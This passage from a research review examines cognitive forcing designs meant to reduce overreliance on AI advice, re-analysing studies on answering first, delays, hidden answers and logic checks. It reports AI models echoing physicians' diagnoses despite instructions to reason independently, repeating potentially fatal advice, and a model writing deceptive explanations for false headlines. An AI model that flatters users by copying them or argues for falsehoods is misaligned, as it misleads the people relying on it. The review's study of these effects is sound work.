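Much of the later work on cognitive forcing in AI builds on an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. They analysed results from 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each of a series of meal photographs, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that had few carbohydrates but a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so someone guessing would find the right ingredient 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

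A simulated AI helped with the task and was right on 75% of the questions. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Its explanation was then misleading by error rather than by design, and a careful user could have caught the mistake by comparing the listed ingredients with the photograph.

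The experiment had six conditions:

- **No AI.** Participants saw only the photograph and the two lists.
- **Explanation.** The AI's suggestion and explanation appeared at once.
- **Uncertainty.** This was the same, except that the AI also gave its confidence as a percentage when it was unsure.
- **Answer first.** Participants made both choices alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their choices. (The paper calls this design "update".)
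- **Wait.** A message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion and explanation appeared.
- **On request.** Participants saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.

Each participant answered 12 scored questions under each of two randomly chosen conditions, and three of the 12 came with a wrong suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues then combined the two designs that showed everything at once (labeled "plain explanations" in the table) and compared them with the three forcing designs.

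| Measure | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made both correctly when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI on both choices when it was wrong | n/a | 30% | 26% |

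The "no AI" figures for wrong suggestions come from people who answered the same questions without help. Nearly half of them identified the main source of carbohydrates, compared with only 8% of people given plain explanations. Forcing raised this to 27%, reversing a little under half of the drop caused by the wrong suggestions.

The well-known drop in overreliance with cognitive forcing, from 64% to 48%, applies only to the first choice (p = 0.003). On the full decision, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but the change was not significant. When the AI was wrong, people made fully correct decisions more often with forcing, but still only 9% of the time.

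Forcing did not improve accuracy over all questions. To average 56% overall, people with plain explanations must have found the carbohydrate source about 72% of the time when the AI was right. The corresponding figure for people with forcing is about 67%. (These estimates are rough because the published averages come from a statistical model.) Forcing therefore raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. If the AI had been wrong on only one question in 20 and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered their overall accuracy by about 4 points.

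The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other on any measure. However, each was tested on only about 130 decisions where the AI was wrong, which is too few to show that they work equally well. The experiment is therefore evidence for forcing designs as a group, but it doesn't show whether answering first works in particular.

### Did people dislike the designs that worked?

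Buçinca and colleagues also reported a trade-off, in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Other researchers often repeat this as a reason to be careful with cognitive forcing. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), give it little support:

| Statement | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
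| I would like to use this system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| I trust this AI's suggestions | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| I found this task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Only complexity ratings differed significantly between forcing and plain explanations. People found the task no harder with forcing, and the small drops in preference and trust could be due to chance. Ratings also did not differ significantly between the individual designs within each category.

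The claim of a trade-off rests instead on correlations. People who trusted the AI or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, while people who found the task difficult were better at finding the carbohydrate source on those questions. But these correlations can arise from differences between people, even if the interface design had no effect on anyone's opinion. Someone who trusts AI will tend to follow its wrong suggestions under any design, and someone who catches it making mistakes has good reason to rate it lower afterwards.

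A trade-off may still exist, because the average ratings point toward one. But a designer who reads only the paper's summary would expect a much bigger problem with user acceptance than the experiment found.

### Who gained from forcing

To test whether forcing mainly helped people who already liked to think, the researchers measured Need for Cognition with four survey items, split participants at the median and analysed each half separately. The table gives results for questions where the AI was wrong, with an asterisk marking a significant difference between forcing and plain explanations.

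| Measure | High: plain | High: forcing | Low: plain | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source | 8% | 29%* | 9% | 26%* |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57%* | 50% | 37% |
| Made both choices correctly | 2% | 11%* | 3% | 6% |
| Followed the AI on both choices | 39% | 32% | 22% | 19% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing helped people high in Need for Cognition more. On the full decision, the half of participants higher in Need for Cognition gained 9 percentage points and the other half gained 3. But the gains in finding the carbohydrate source were similar, at 21 and 17 points. The conclusion also relies on the effect being significant in one half and not in the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the two effects differ. The paper doesn't report such a test.

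With plain explanations, people high in Need for Cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, chose the AI's wrong ingredient more often than people low in it (77% compared with 50%). This is partly because people low in Need for Cognition made more mistakes of their own. Still, enjoying thinking didn't protect people from a wrong suggestion that appeared immediately.

Forcing helped people high in Need for Cognition (those who enjoy thinking) the most, but it also significantly lowered their ratings of trust, from 3.89 to 3.56, and preference, from 3.75 to 3.44. Perhaps they thought less of the AI because they caught more of its errors. The other half's ratings did not change significantly, which Buçinca and colleagues take as a hint that people who get less enjoyment from thinking might accept stricter interventions.

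### Answering first with a risk score

Green and Chen (2019) tested answering first as a separate condition in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. Their participants, also from Mechanical Turk, each judged 40 real cases from short descriptions. In one experiment, 1,156 people estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. In the other, 732 people estimated the chance that a borrower would default on a loan.

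Some participants worked alone, while others saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk in one of five ways. In the answer-first version, they gave their own estimate, saw the algorithm's and then gave another. Green and Chen scored every estimate with this formula, in which the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

Someone who gives a 30% risk of default to a borrower who repays the loan scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The table gives the average scores:

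| Who made the estimate | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People answering first, before seeing the algorithm's estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| People who saw the algorithm's estimate at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People answering first, after seeing the algorithm's estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People scored highest in both experiments when they answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate. But the advantage over seeing the estimate immediately was only 0.03 standard deviations for defendants and 0.05 for loans. People would still have done better by copying the algorithm every time.

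The second row of the table is more surprising, because these people did much better than people who never saw the algorithm, even though they had not yet seen its estimate for the case in front of them. Green and Chen think that the algorithm's estimates on earlier cases had taught them what to expect. This learning accounts for most of the improvement over working alone, and it would help only if the adviser were fairly reliable. A user who learned from deceptive explanations would presumably give a worse first answer to the next question.

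There is no sign that answering first made people better at telling good estimates from bad ones. They did not rely more on the algorithm when it was more accurate, and at the end, those who had seen it perform worse rated it as more accurate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reaches a similar conclusion from another experiment that compared the two orders. Deciding first can improve people's overall level of reliance, but it doesn't necessarily help them recognise when the AI's answer is better than their own.

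Participants who answered first showed less racial bias when they adjusted the algorithm's estimates. Those who saw the estimate right away tended to raise it for Black defendants and lower it for White defendants, with a gap of 2.3 percentage points between the two adjustments, compared with 0.6 points among those who answered first.

### Radiologists who kept their first answers

Professionals might behave differently from online workers because they can draw on more knowledge for a first answer. Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, which provides pet healthcare. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool flagged the findings it considered likely and gave a confidence score for each, but no further explanation. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight saw it only after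 making their own diagnoses.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start marked the finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The difference was significant only at the study's lenient threshold of 0.1 (p = 0.07), and it came almost entirely from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. On critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%, possibly because the radiologists considered these more carefully regardless of what the AI indicated.

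Answering first reduced agreement with the AI whether it was right or wrong. On the findings where experts usually agree, and the true answer is therefore most reliable, accuracy looked like this:

| | AI shown at once | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

The AI was right about 94% of all findings, so the small loss in the first row matters more than the gain in the second. Overall accuracy was 91% when users saw the AI's answer at once and 90% when they answered first. The study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

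The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses. The procedure made every disagreement with the AI visible, but they changed only about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with its flags. They often spent little time looking at the AI's output.

Answering first did not make the radiologists more curious about their disagreements with the AI. When a radiologist marked a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI's output from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had answered first. The rates varied a lot between individuals, but people who had already made up their minds seemed to take a conflicting flag less seriously.

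Radiologists who answered first took no extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But they found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group (p = 0.11), and rated it much lower for speed. They had already decided when the AI's output appeared, so checking it meant reconsidering their decision.

Experts do not always stick to their first answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts who had made their own baseline assessments moved, on average, about half the distance towards the AI's answer when given its advice. The AI's influence seemed stronger under time pressure. The type of answer may explain some of the contrast with the radiologists. Someone with a numerical estimate can move partway towards the AI's answer, while a radiologist who has marked a finding as absent can only keep or reverse that answer.

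Professionals can also finish a whole task before they consult the AI. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied people who score sleep recordings as they looked for arousals, which are brief interruptions of sleep. They used an AI system either from the start or as a quality check at the end. Using it at the end reduced systematic undercounting by about 24 percentage points more than using it from the start, but timing made no significant difference overall to how well they marked individual arousals. Participants still preferred having the AI from the start because it felt more efficient and gave them confidence.

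### When the AI sees the user's answer

Unlike a flag on an X-ray, a chatbot's answer can depend on what the user has already written, which creates a problem that the earlier experiments didn't have.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians worked on written descriptions of real patients. They listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and the next steps. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases, then pasted their answers into the chat with the case, and kept or revised them. The AI also compared its reasoning with the physician's, including the points on which they disagreed.

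Physicians who had the AI from the start scored 85% on average, and those who answered before seeing the AI's answer scored 82%. The difference was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points against it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, physicians who had the AI from the start scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points.

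These physicians were much more willing to revise than the radiologists had been. Before seeing the AI's response, the answer-first group scored 75%. After they saw it, their scores for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI's written reasons and list of disagreements may have given them more information than a red flag on a screen. They also enjoyed the tool as much as the other group did, with 98% saying so.

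The AI working alone scored higher than the physicians did without it, and the researchers did not plant any errors. The trial therefore mostly measured how well physicians took good advice. It can't show how well answering first would have protected them from a persuasive wrong diagnosis.

While reading the transcripts, Everett and colleagues noticed that the AI was copying the physicians. They had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. But in 48% of a sample of answer-first cases, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3% of cases where it had not seen a physician's answers.

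Asking users to answer first is meant to expose disagreements between them and the AI. An AI that repeats the user's answer hides those disagreements. It may give fluent reasons for a wrong answer, and the user will take this as confirmation from an independent source.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published medical cases, first without and then with a clinician's reasoning. When the clinician's list of diagnoses left out the correct one, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was largest for GPT-4o, at 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro was hardly affected. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, although much of that gain may also have come from copying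 the list.

Some models also repeated dangerous advice. Lopez and colleagues added next steps that an inexperienced clinician might recommend, and had experts rate the harm each could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could lead to a patient's death, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. When the researchers told three models that the clinician was uncertain, all three regained the diagnostic accuracy they had lost to misleading input.

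A more reliable fix is to keep the user's first answer out of the model's input. The interface can store that answer separately, or it can generate the AI's answer in advance and hide it until the user has submitted theirs. Users who want to discuss a disagreement can share their answer afterwards, but the AI's original answer should stay on the screen.

Berger and colleagues go further by taking the final decision away from the person who answered first. A person and an AI system decide independently, and a tiebreaker settles any disagreement. This did better than giving people the AI's answer as advice, even with explanations, except where people were no more accurate than a coin flip. When the AI was right, the tiebreaker, who had no first answer to defend, sided with it more often than people who had received its answer as advice. But someone has to be available to break ties, which may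 be realistic in a hospital but not for a person checking a headline at home.

### Writing an answer first

Participants in most of these experiments made a choice or gave a number, and none of the experiments used explanations written to deceive. Many people instead use chatbots to write text, where they can mix part of a wrong answer into their own.

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) studied this with 34 employees of a large company in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*. Participants answered eight questions from staff about topics such as parental leave and travel policy. For each question, they had the relevant company document and a reply suggested by a language model. Four of the suggestions were hallucinations, which sounded plausible but were not supported by the document.

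The researchers assigned each person to one of three forcing steps and applied it to half of that person's tasks. One group had to write their own reply before seeing the AI's, and could then submit either reply or a mixture of the two. Another group had to read the document first. The third saw coloured highlighting on the parts of the document that most resembled the AI's reply.

The researchers scored the final replies on six yes-or-no questions about accuracy, completeness and faithfulness to the document. Quality averaged 5.77 when the AI's suggestion was correct and 4.34 when it was a hallucination. None of the forcing steps, including writing a reply first, significantly reduced this gap.

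This is limited evidence against writing first, because each group had only about 11 people and the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants also used some of the AI's text in only 13% of tasks with a hallucination, compared with 92% of tasks with a correct suggestion, which left little overreliance for a forcing step to reduce. The four questions with hallucinations also differed from the four with correct suggestions, so some of the drop in quality may have come from harder questions.

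Ashktorab and colleagues warn that a demanding forcing step might make people rely on the AI more on tasks without one. On such tasks, people in the write-first group used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. The researchers suspect that the write-first group was saving effort to make up for the extra work on other tasks, and one participant complained that it was easier to edit a reply than to start from scratch.

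However, the comparison is between different people and was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09). The tasks also came in random order, so some tasks without the step came before any with it. To find out whether people rely on the AI more once the step is removed, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after.

Answering first can fail to protect someone who does not know the answer, because they have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's. One participant first wrote, sensibly, that they did not have the information. After seeing the AI's hallucinated reply, they told the customer that their benefits might be reduced or eliminated depending on their income.

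Other participants combined the AI's text with a correct answer, even when the two conflicted. On a question about hotels for personal trips, the AI wrongly suggested that employees could use the company credit card. One participant kept that sentence and then added the correct rule, to pay with a personal card. The usual measures of reliance, which count an answer as either accepted or rejected, have no category for a reply like this.

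## Delaying, hiding or shortening the AI's answer

People who have no answer of their own get little from answering first, and those who have one may resent having to write it down. A designer can instead hold back part of the AI's output and leave users free to think in the meantime. A delayed reveal shows the AI's answer only after a wait. An on-request design hides it until the user clicks a button. A partial explanation comes with the answer but leaves out some of the reasons.

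None of these procedures makes users think. Each one opens a gap, and the effect depends on what people do with it:

| Procedure | What the user should do in the gap | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed reveal | Form a view before the answer arrives | They switch to another tab and come back to the same answer and the same reasons |
| On request | Try the question, then ask for the AI's answer if they need it | They click at once, which makes the system an ordinary chatbot |
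| Partial explanation | Work out the missing steps and check that they hold | They accept the answer on fewer reasons, or fill the gap with a guess |

No published experiment seems to have tested delaying, hiding or shortening the AI's answer against explanations written to deceive. Researchers have tested these methods with ordinary errors or no errors, so their value against deception can only be inferred.

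### What people do while they wait

The most encouraging result for delays comes from *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019). In online and in-person experiments, different people saw fast and slow versions of an algorithm that gave advice on simple visual recognition tasks. When the advice came slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. If the delay had only made people cautious, they would have followed both less.

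In interviews, the in-person participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. The task suited this because people could form an estimate from what they saw. Someone waiting for a verdict on a headline may have only a feeling that it sounds unlikely. The experiments also compared good algorithms with bad ones, so people may have learned which kind they were dealing with, which is easier than spotting one wrong answer from a system that is usually right.

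Professionals under time pressure also use the time before the AI's recommendation to choose their own answer. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), clinicians worked through written medical emergencies and could answer before the recommendation appeared. The recommendation was wrong in 71 of the cases analysed. The clinicians had already chosen an answer in at least 58 of these, and they changed it in only three. But an early answer protected them only from the AI's mistakes. They kept 26 early answers that were wrong. When the recommendation was right, they corrected 15 wrong answers and kept 51. This resembles the veterinary radiologists who answered first and then hardly revised anything, although nobody had required these clinicians to commit to an answer.

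Ordinary chatbot users seem less likely to use the waiting time productively than the reflective participants in the interviews. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people do short writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o, which began each reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Afterwards, 140 people said they had noticed a delay and described how it had affected them. Only five of them mentioned using the time productively, for instance to reread the instructions or plan the next question, and all five had waited 9 seconds. This is probably an undercount, because participants were asked how delays had influenced their behaviour and judgments, not what they had done while waiting.

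Nine seconds may also be close to the longest useful delay. A longer delay gives people more time to think, but it also makes them more likely to leave. According to older research that Tan and colleagues review, attention starts to drift after about 10 seconds, and by about 15 seconds people become likely to turn to something else. Buçinca and colleagues tested a 30-second wait.

A designer can instead put the wait after the AI's answer. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried both positions with about 30 people in each condition. Participants answered 30 two-option science questions. For each, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, made a final choice and then learned whether they and the AI had been right. After every question they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

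In one condition, people whose trust had fallen below 5 saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the AI's prediction. This didn't improve their accuracy or reduce their mistakes about when to follow the AI. In another, people whose trust had risen above 8 saw the prediction, were told to consider it carefully and had to wait 10 seconds before deciding. This reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

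The experiment can't show whether a pause works better after the AI's prediction than before it. The two pauses were given to people with opposite problems, and only the pause after the prediction came with an instruction to think. Everyone had also given their own answer before either pause began, so a pause before the prediction could add little.

A pause after the answer could work differently with a deceptive explanation on the screen. Participants in this experiment saw only a prediction and a percentage, so they had to think about the question itself. Readers of the Abort-a-Palooza explanation would have ten extra seconds to think about the bus tour it describes. Some would notice that a tour doesn't prove the headline, and others would just absorb the details.

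Delaying the AI's answer doesn't make its explanation any less persuasive. A delay can help only if users choose to form their own view while they wait, which answering first requires them to do. A delay therefore seems unlikely to protect people better than answering first, which didn't stop deceptive explanations from persuading people in the headline experiment.

### Does a slow answer look like a better one?

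Users may also assume that a slower answer has been worked out more carefully. If so, a delay meant to encourage doubt could make a wrong answer more convincing.

The experiment by Tan and colleagues gives some support to this worry. The same model wrote all the replies, and the screen showed only a pulsing cursor during the wait. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. The 9-second group also rated the replies more useful than the 2-second group did (6.44 compared with 6.19), but this result is weaker, since usefulness was one of seven ratings and the effect of delay on it had a p-value of 0.028. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

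Ratings of trust did not differ significantly, however, and the delay had no detectable effect on how often people sent prompts or copied the AI's text. The type of task had more effect on these behaviors. People asked to create something, such as a slogan, sent an average of 6.2 prompts, while people working on advice tasks sent 5.1.

The experiment measured perception and behaviour but not accuracy. A slogan task has no right answer, and the researchers planted no errors. The results therefore show that a delay can make a reply seem more thoughtful, but not whether it leads people to accept more false replies.

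Other research points the opposite way. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 people. In one, 486 people imagined they were sales officers and judged forecasts that had come either quickly or slowly. The table gives their average ratings of accuracy, from 1 to 7:

| Source of the forecast | Fast | Slow |
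|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

People thought both the colleague and the algorithm had put more effort into slow forecasts. But they took effort as a sign of quality only for the colleague, apparently because 79% of them considered forecasting easy for an algorithm.

In another study, 236 people judged an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, and each person saw only fast or only slow predictions. People rated the slow predictions lower than the fast ones, and the gap grew with experience, from 0.44 points on the first match to 0.78 on the last. In a further study with money at stake, people were more willing to rely on fast algorithmic predictions than on slow ones.

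These results may conflict less than they seem to. Efendić and colleagues asked about statistical algorithms, and a user may well think that giving career advice is harder for a machine than forecasting sales. In two smaller studies, the researchers told people that some predictions were difficult because little information was available. Slow predictions then seemed more accurate than fast ones, on average across human and algorithmic sources. Participants in most of these studies also read that a prediction had come "after a long pause" instead of waiting for it themselves. That wording draws attention to the delay in a way that a pulsing cursor doesn't.

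Chatbot companies may be strengthening the association between slowness and quality. Tan and colleagues note that users can now often choose between a quick model and a slower one that reasons longer to be more accurate. Someone who has learned this association from real products has a good reason to trust a slow reply, and an artificial delay would exploit that trust.

But there is little evidence that people act on this impression. Srinivasan and Thomason showed a "thinking" message when the AI was doing no extra work, hoping to win over people who trusted the system too little. The message had no clear effect on those people's decisions. Park and colleagues' participants followed bad algorithms less when these were slow, which also doesn't fit the simple idea that slowness impresses people.

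A designer can reduce the risk by being honest about the wait. A message that the AI is processing an image, like the one Buçinca and colleagues used, encourages users to credit the AI with effort. Tan and colleagues warn that such delays can become "performative deliberation", a deceptive design that imitates mental effort. They suggest filling a pause with a short question, such as what the user expects the answer to include. They haven't tested this, but it would at least give users something to do and make clear that the pause is for their own thinking.

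### Hiding the answer behind a button

If the AI's answer is shown only on request, people who are sure of their own answer can carry on without seeing it. A deceptive explanation then can't mislead them, but they also miss any good advice they would have taken. The people who ask for it are more likely to be those who don't know the answer, and the adviser experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that these people are also the easiest to mislead.

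Some people click to see the AI's answer almost every time, as unpaid participants did in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. In Studies 2 and 3, where participants could choose whether to consult the AI, those with access to it scored about 17 or 18 percentage points lower than those without. In Study 4, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the gap was 20 points. The comparison is rough because these were separate studies, but requiring a click doesn't seem to have prevented much of the harm. Shaw and Nave's participants were more selective about consulting the AI, but they still followed most of the wrong answers they received.

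The on-request condition in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment was too small to judge separately from the other forcing designs.

A designer could also show the verdict but hide the explanation until the user clicks "Why?" Most users would see "This is TRUE" beside the Abort-a-Palooza headline without the explanation about a bus tour. But the headline experiment showed that the bare verdict causes most of the harm. The users who click may also be those who doubt the verdict, so they would see the deceptive explanation just when they might have rejected the verdict.

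Srinivasan and Thomason's work suggests that explanations persuade people who distrust an AI. In one of their experiments, people answered science questions with help from LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. People with low trust rejected 65.1% of the correct answers that contradicted their own when they saw no explanation, and 44.4% when the system explained its answer. Deceptive explanations could plausibly make such people less likely to reject wrong answers too, but this is a guess.

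### Leaving out part of the explanation

Partial explanations are meant to make users supply the rest of the reasoning themselves. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested them in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) and found that they reduced overreliance, though the benefit depended on the person and the task. De Jong explains in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) that the effect varied with Need for Cognition, and that participants engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason independently but otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion.

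So on hard questions, people may treat a partial explanation much as they would a bare answer. People who feel able to reason can also be wrong, as the many confident wrong answers in Jones and colleagues' experiments showed.

De Jong also expects reactions to differ with experience. Novices may benefit when a system withholds its suggestions because they get practice at reasoning, while experts who can already evaluate the advice may find the same design tedious. This argument is about withholding in general, and de Jong notes that most of the evidence on such designs comes from single sessions.

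Experiments that removed the explanation give a rough idea of what shortening it might achieve if users did no extra thinking. In the headline experiment, wrong verdicts were slightly less persuasive without reasons. In an exploratory analysis by Marusich and colleagues, people were best at distinguishing correct predictions from wrong ones when they saw only the prediction.

However, removing explanations can cause more errors than it prevents. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no explanation agreed with the AI 4.6 percentage points less often when it was wrong, but also 11 points less often when it was right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right on 90 questions out of 100, leaving out the explanations would prevent fewer than one error and cause about ten. A partial explanation has to prompt enough thinking to make up for errors of this kind.

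Shortening a deceptive explanation can also remove the evidence against it. GPT-3's explanation supporting the Abort-a-Palooza headline includes a campaign name, "Abortion Without Apology". The name makes the story sound researched, but it is also the best clue on the screen that the explanation is deceptive, because the headline uses a different name. Cutting the explanation to "Planned Parenthood is launching a nationwide bus tour" would remove this persuasive detail, but the user would lose the clue and have one less thing to search for.

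The same problem arises with accidental errors. Two population figures showed that the chatbot Theta's answer about Brazil was wrong, and a designer who hid either one would remove the contradiction. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when there was no explanation (78.2%). This result rests on only three contradictory explanations, but it suggests that a bad explanation can sometimes protect users better than no explanation. Software that shortens explanations cannot reliably identify which sentences would have revealed the error.

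The designer's choice of what to leave out therefore matters as much as the amount left out. If the system states the facts and leaves users to draw the conclusion, they can more easily see when it doesn't follow. For example, a reader who has to infer an Abort-a-Palooza announcement from a bus tour may notice that the tour doesn't support that inference. Bo and colleagues' implied answers used a similar principle, with mixed results.

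This approach could backfire if the deceptive explanation is logically valid. Suppose the AI cites an invented press release announcing the event and leaves the user to draw the conclusion. The user will reason correctly and reach a false conclusion. They may believe it more firmly than if the AI had told them, because they worked it out themselves, although nobody has tested this with deceptive AI explanations.

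## Asking users to check the logic

Delays and partial explanations leave users to decide what to think about. A logic check prompts them to consider whether the AI's reasons support its answer and whether those reasons are true. Users can often tell whether the reasons support the answer by thinking carefully, but they usually need outside facts to tell whether the reasons are true.

### What a logic check can catch

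The table shows two ways an AI could defend the headline that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. Explanation A follows the example by Danry and colleagues, and explanation B is invented.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| First reason | Vaccine makers use lyophilisation and chromatography | Vaccine production releases more greenhouse gas than any other activity |
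| Second reason | These processes release greenhouse gases | Whichever activity releases the most is the leading cause of the climate crisis |
| If both reasons were true, would the headline have to be true? | No | Yes |
| What users need to find the fault | To notice that neither reason gives an amount | Emissions figures for vaccine production and other industries |

To check whether an argument is valid, a user supposes that every reason is true and asks whether the conclusion could still be false. Explanation A fails this test, because many activities release some greenhouse gas without being the leading cause of anything. A user can see this without knowing what chromatography is.

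Explanation B passes the same check. Its conclusion follows, but its first reason is false, and rereading the argument won't reveal that.

An AI can also make a weak argument valid by adding a false statement. Explanation A would be valid if it also said that these processes release more gas than any other industry. A better question might therefore be "What else would have to be true for this answer to follow?" For explanation A, vaccine production would have to release more gas than anything else, which is a specific claim the user can look up.

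A strict validity check can also make people reject correct answers. Suppose an AI says that a restaurant is closed on Mondays because its website lists no Monday hours. This is a good reason, but it doesn't prove the answer, since the website could be out of date. Most everyday reasons are like this. For ordinary chatbot answers, users should probably be asked how strongly the reasons support the answer, though this is harder to judge than whether they prove it.

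People may also have limited room to improve on invalid arguments, since participants in the headline experiment already seemed to find these arguments less convincing when they supported false headlines.

### Turning an explanation into a question

An AI that has found a flaw in an argument can explain the flaw or ask a question that leads the user to it. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn et al., 2023) compared the two approaches with 204 participants, who judged whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. Some participants received no feedback, some received an AI's explanation, and others received the relevant information as a question. The questions helped people recognise flawed statements significantly better than explanations or no feedback did.

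Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* describes one of the items, a statement that violent video games cause aggression because one player had stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. Half of the participants thought this was logical. When the AI asked whether one aggressive player meant that anyone who plays such games will be aggressive, 70% spotted the faulty generalisation. These figures come from one item and may not reflect the average effect.

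According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also increased people's desire to verify information with additional sources. This would be useful against explanation B, but people may not act on that desire. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants never opened any of the links they were given.

This is encouraging evidence for questions, but the experiment differed greatly from the situation of a user with a misleading explanation. The AI was always correct, and it helped people assess somebody else's argument and never defended a false answer. Its question about video games also pointed directly to the flaw. The experiment therefore shows that people can make good use of a specific hint, which gives them much more information than a general reminder to check the logic.

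A question that begins "does this mean" also invites the answer "no". Designers who copy this approach should test it on sound arguments too, in case it makes people more likely to call any argument flawed.

### Looking for hidden assumptions

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that don't point to a particular flaw. Their 214 online participants reviewed a plan and a draft based on it for each of five writing tasks. GPT-4o had prepared both in advance.

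Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft. A plan for analysing product reviews had an incorrect step, one for reorganising council minutes left out an essential step, and one for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps.

Participants rated how ready the AI's work was to use, responded to a prompt and then rated it again. They also wrote feedback on the work, with a possible bonus for high-quality comments. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions:

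- **Assumptions.** Participants chose at least one step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed. They could pick a suggested assumption or write their own.
- **What if.** Participants chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both.** Participants responded to the assumptions prompt and then the what-if prompt.
- **No prompt.** Participants clicked a "Proceed" button.

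Ghosh and colleagues counted a response as overreliance if the person accepted work that contained a planted error. They counted feedback as accurate if it identified the error or treated error-free work as sound.

In their abstract, they conclude that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance". That prompt had the lowest overreliance rate of the four conditions, but it differed significantly only from the what-if prompt, which had the highest. Because it didn't differ significantly from no prompt, part of its advantage over the what-if prompt may come from the what-if prompt increasing overreliance, although the what-if prompt didn't differ significantly from no prompt either.

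The reported effect size corresponds to a gap of at most about 19 percentage points between the assumptions and what-if groups. The test appears to treat all 285 judgments in these two groups as independent, even though 95 people made three each, which probably makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

### Why the two analyses disagree

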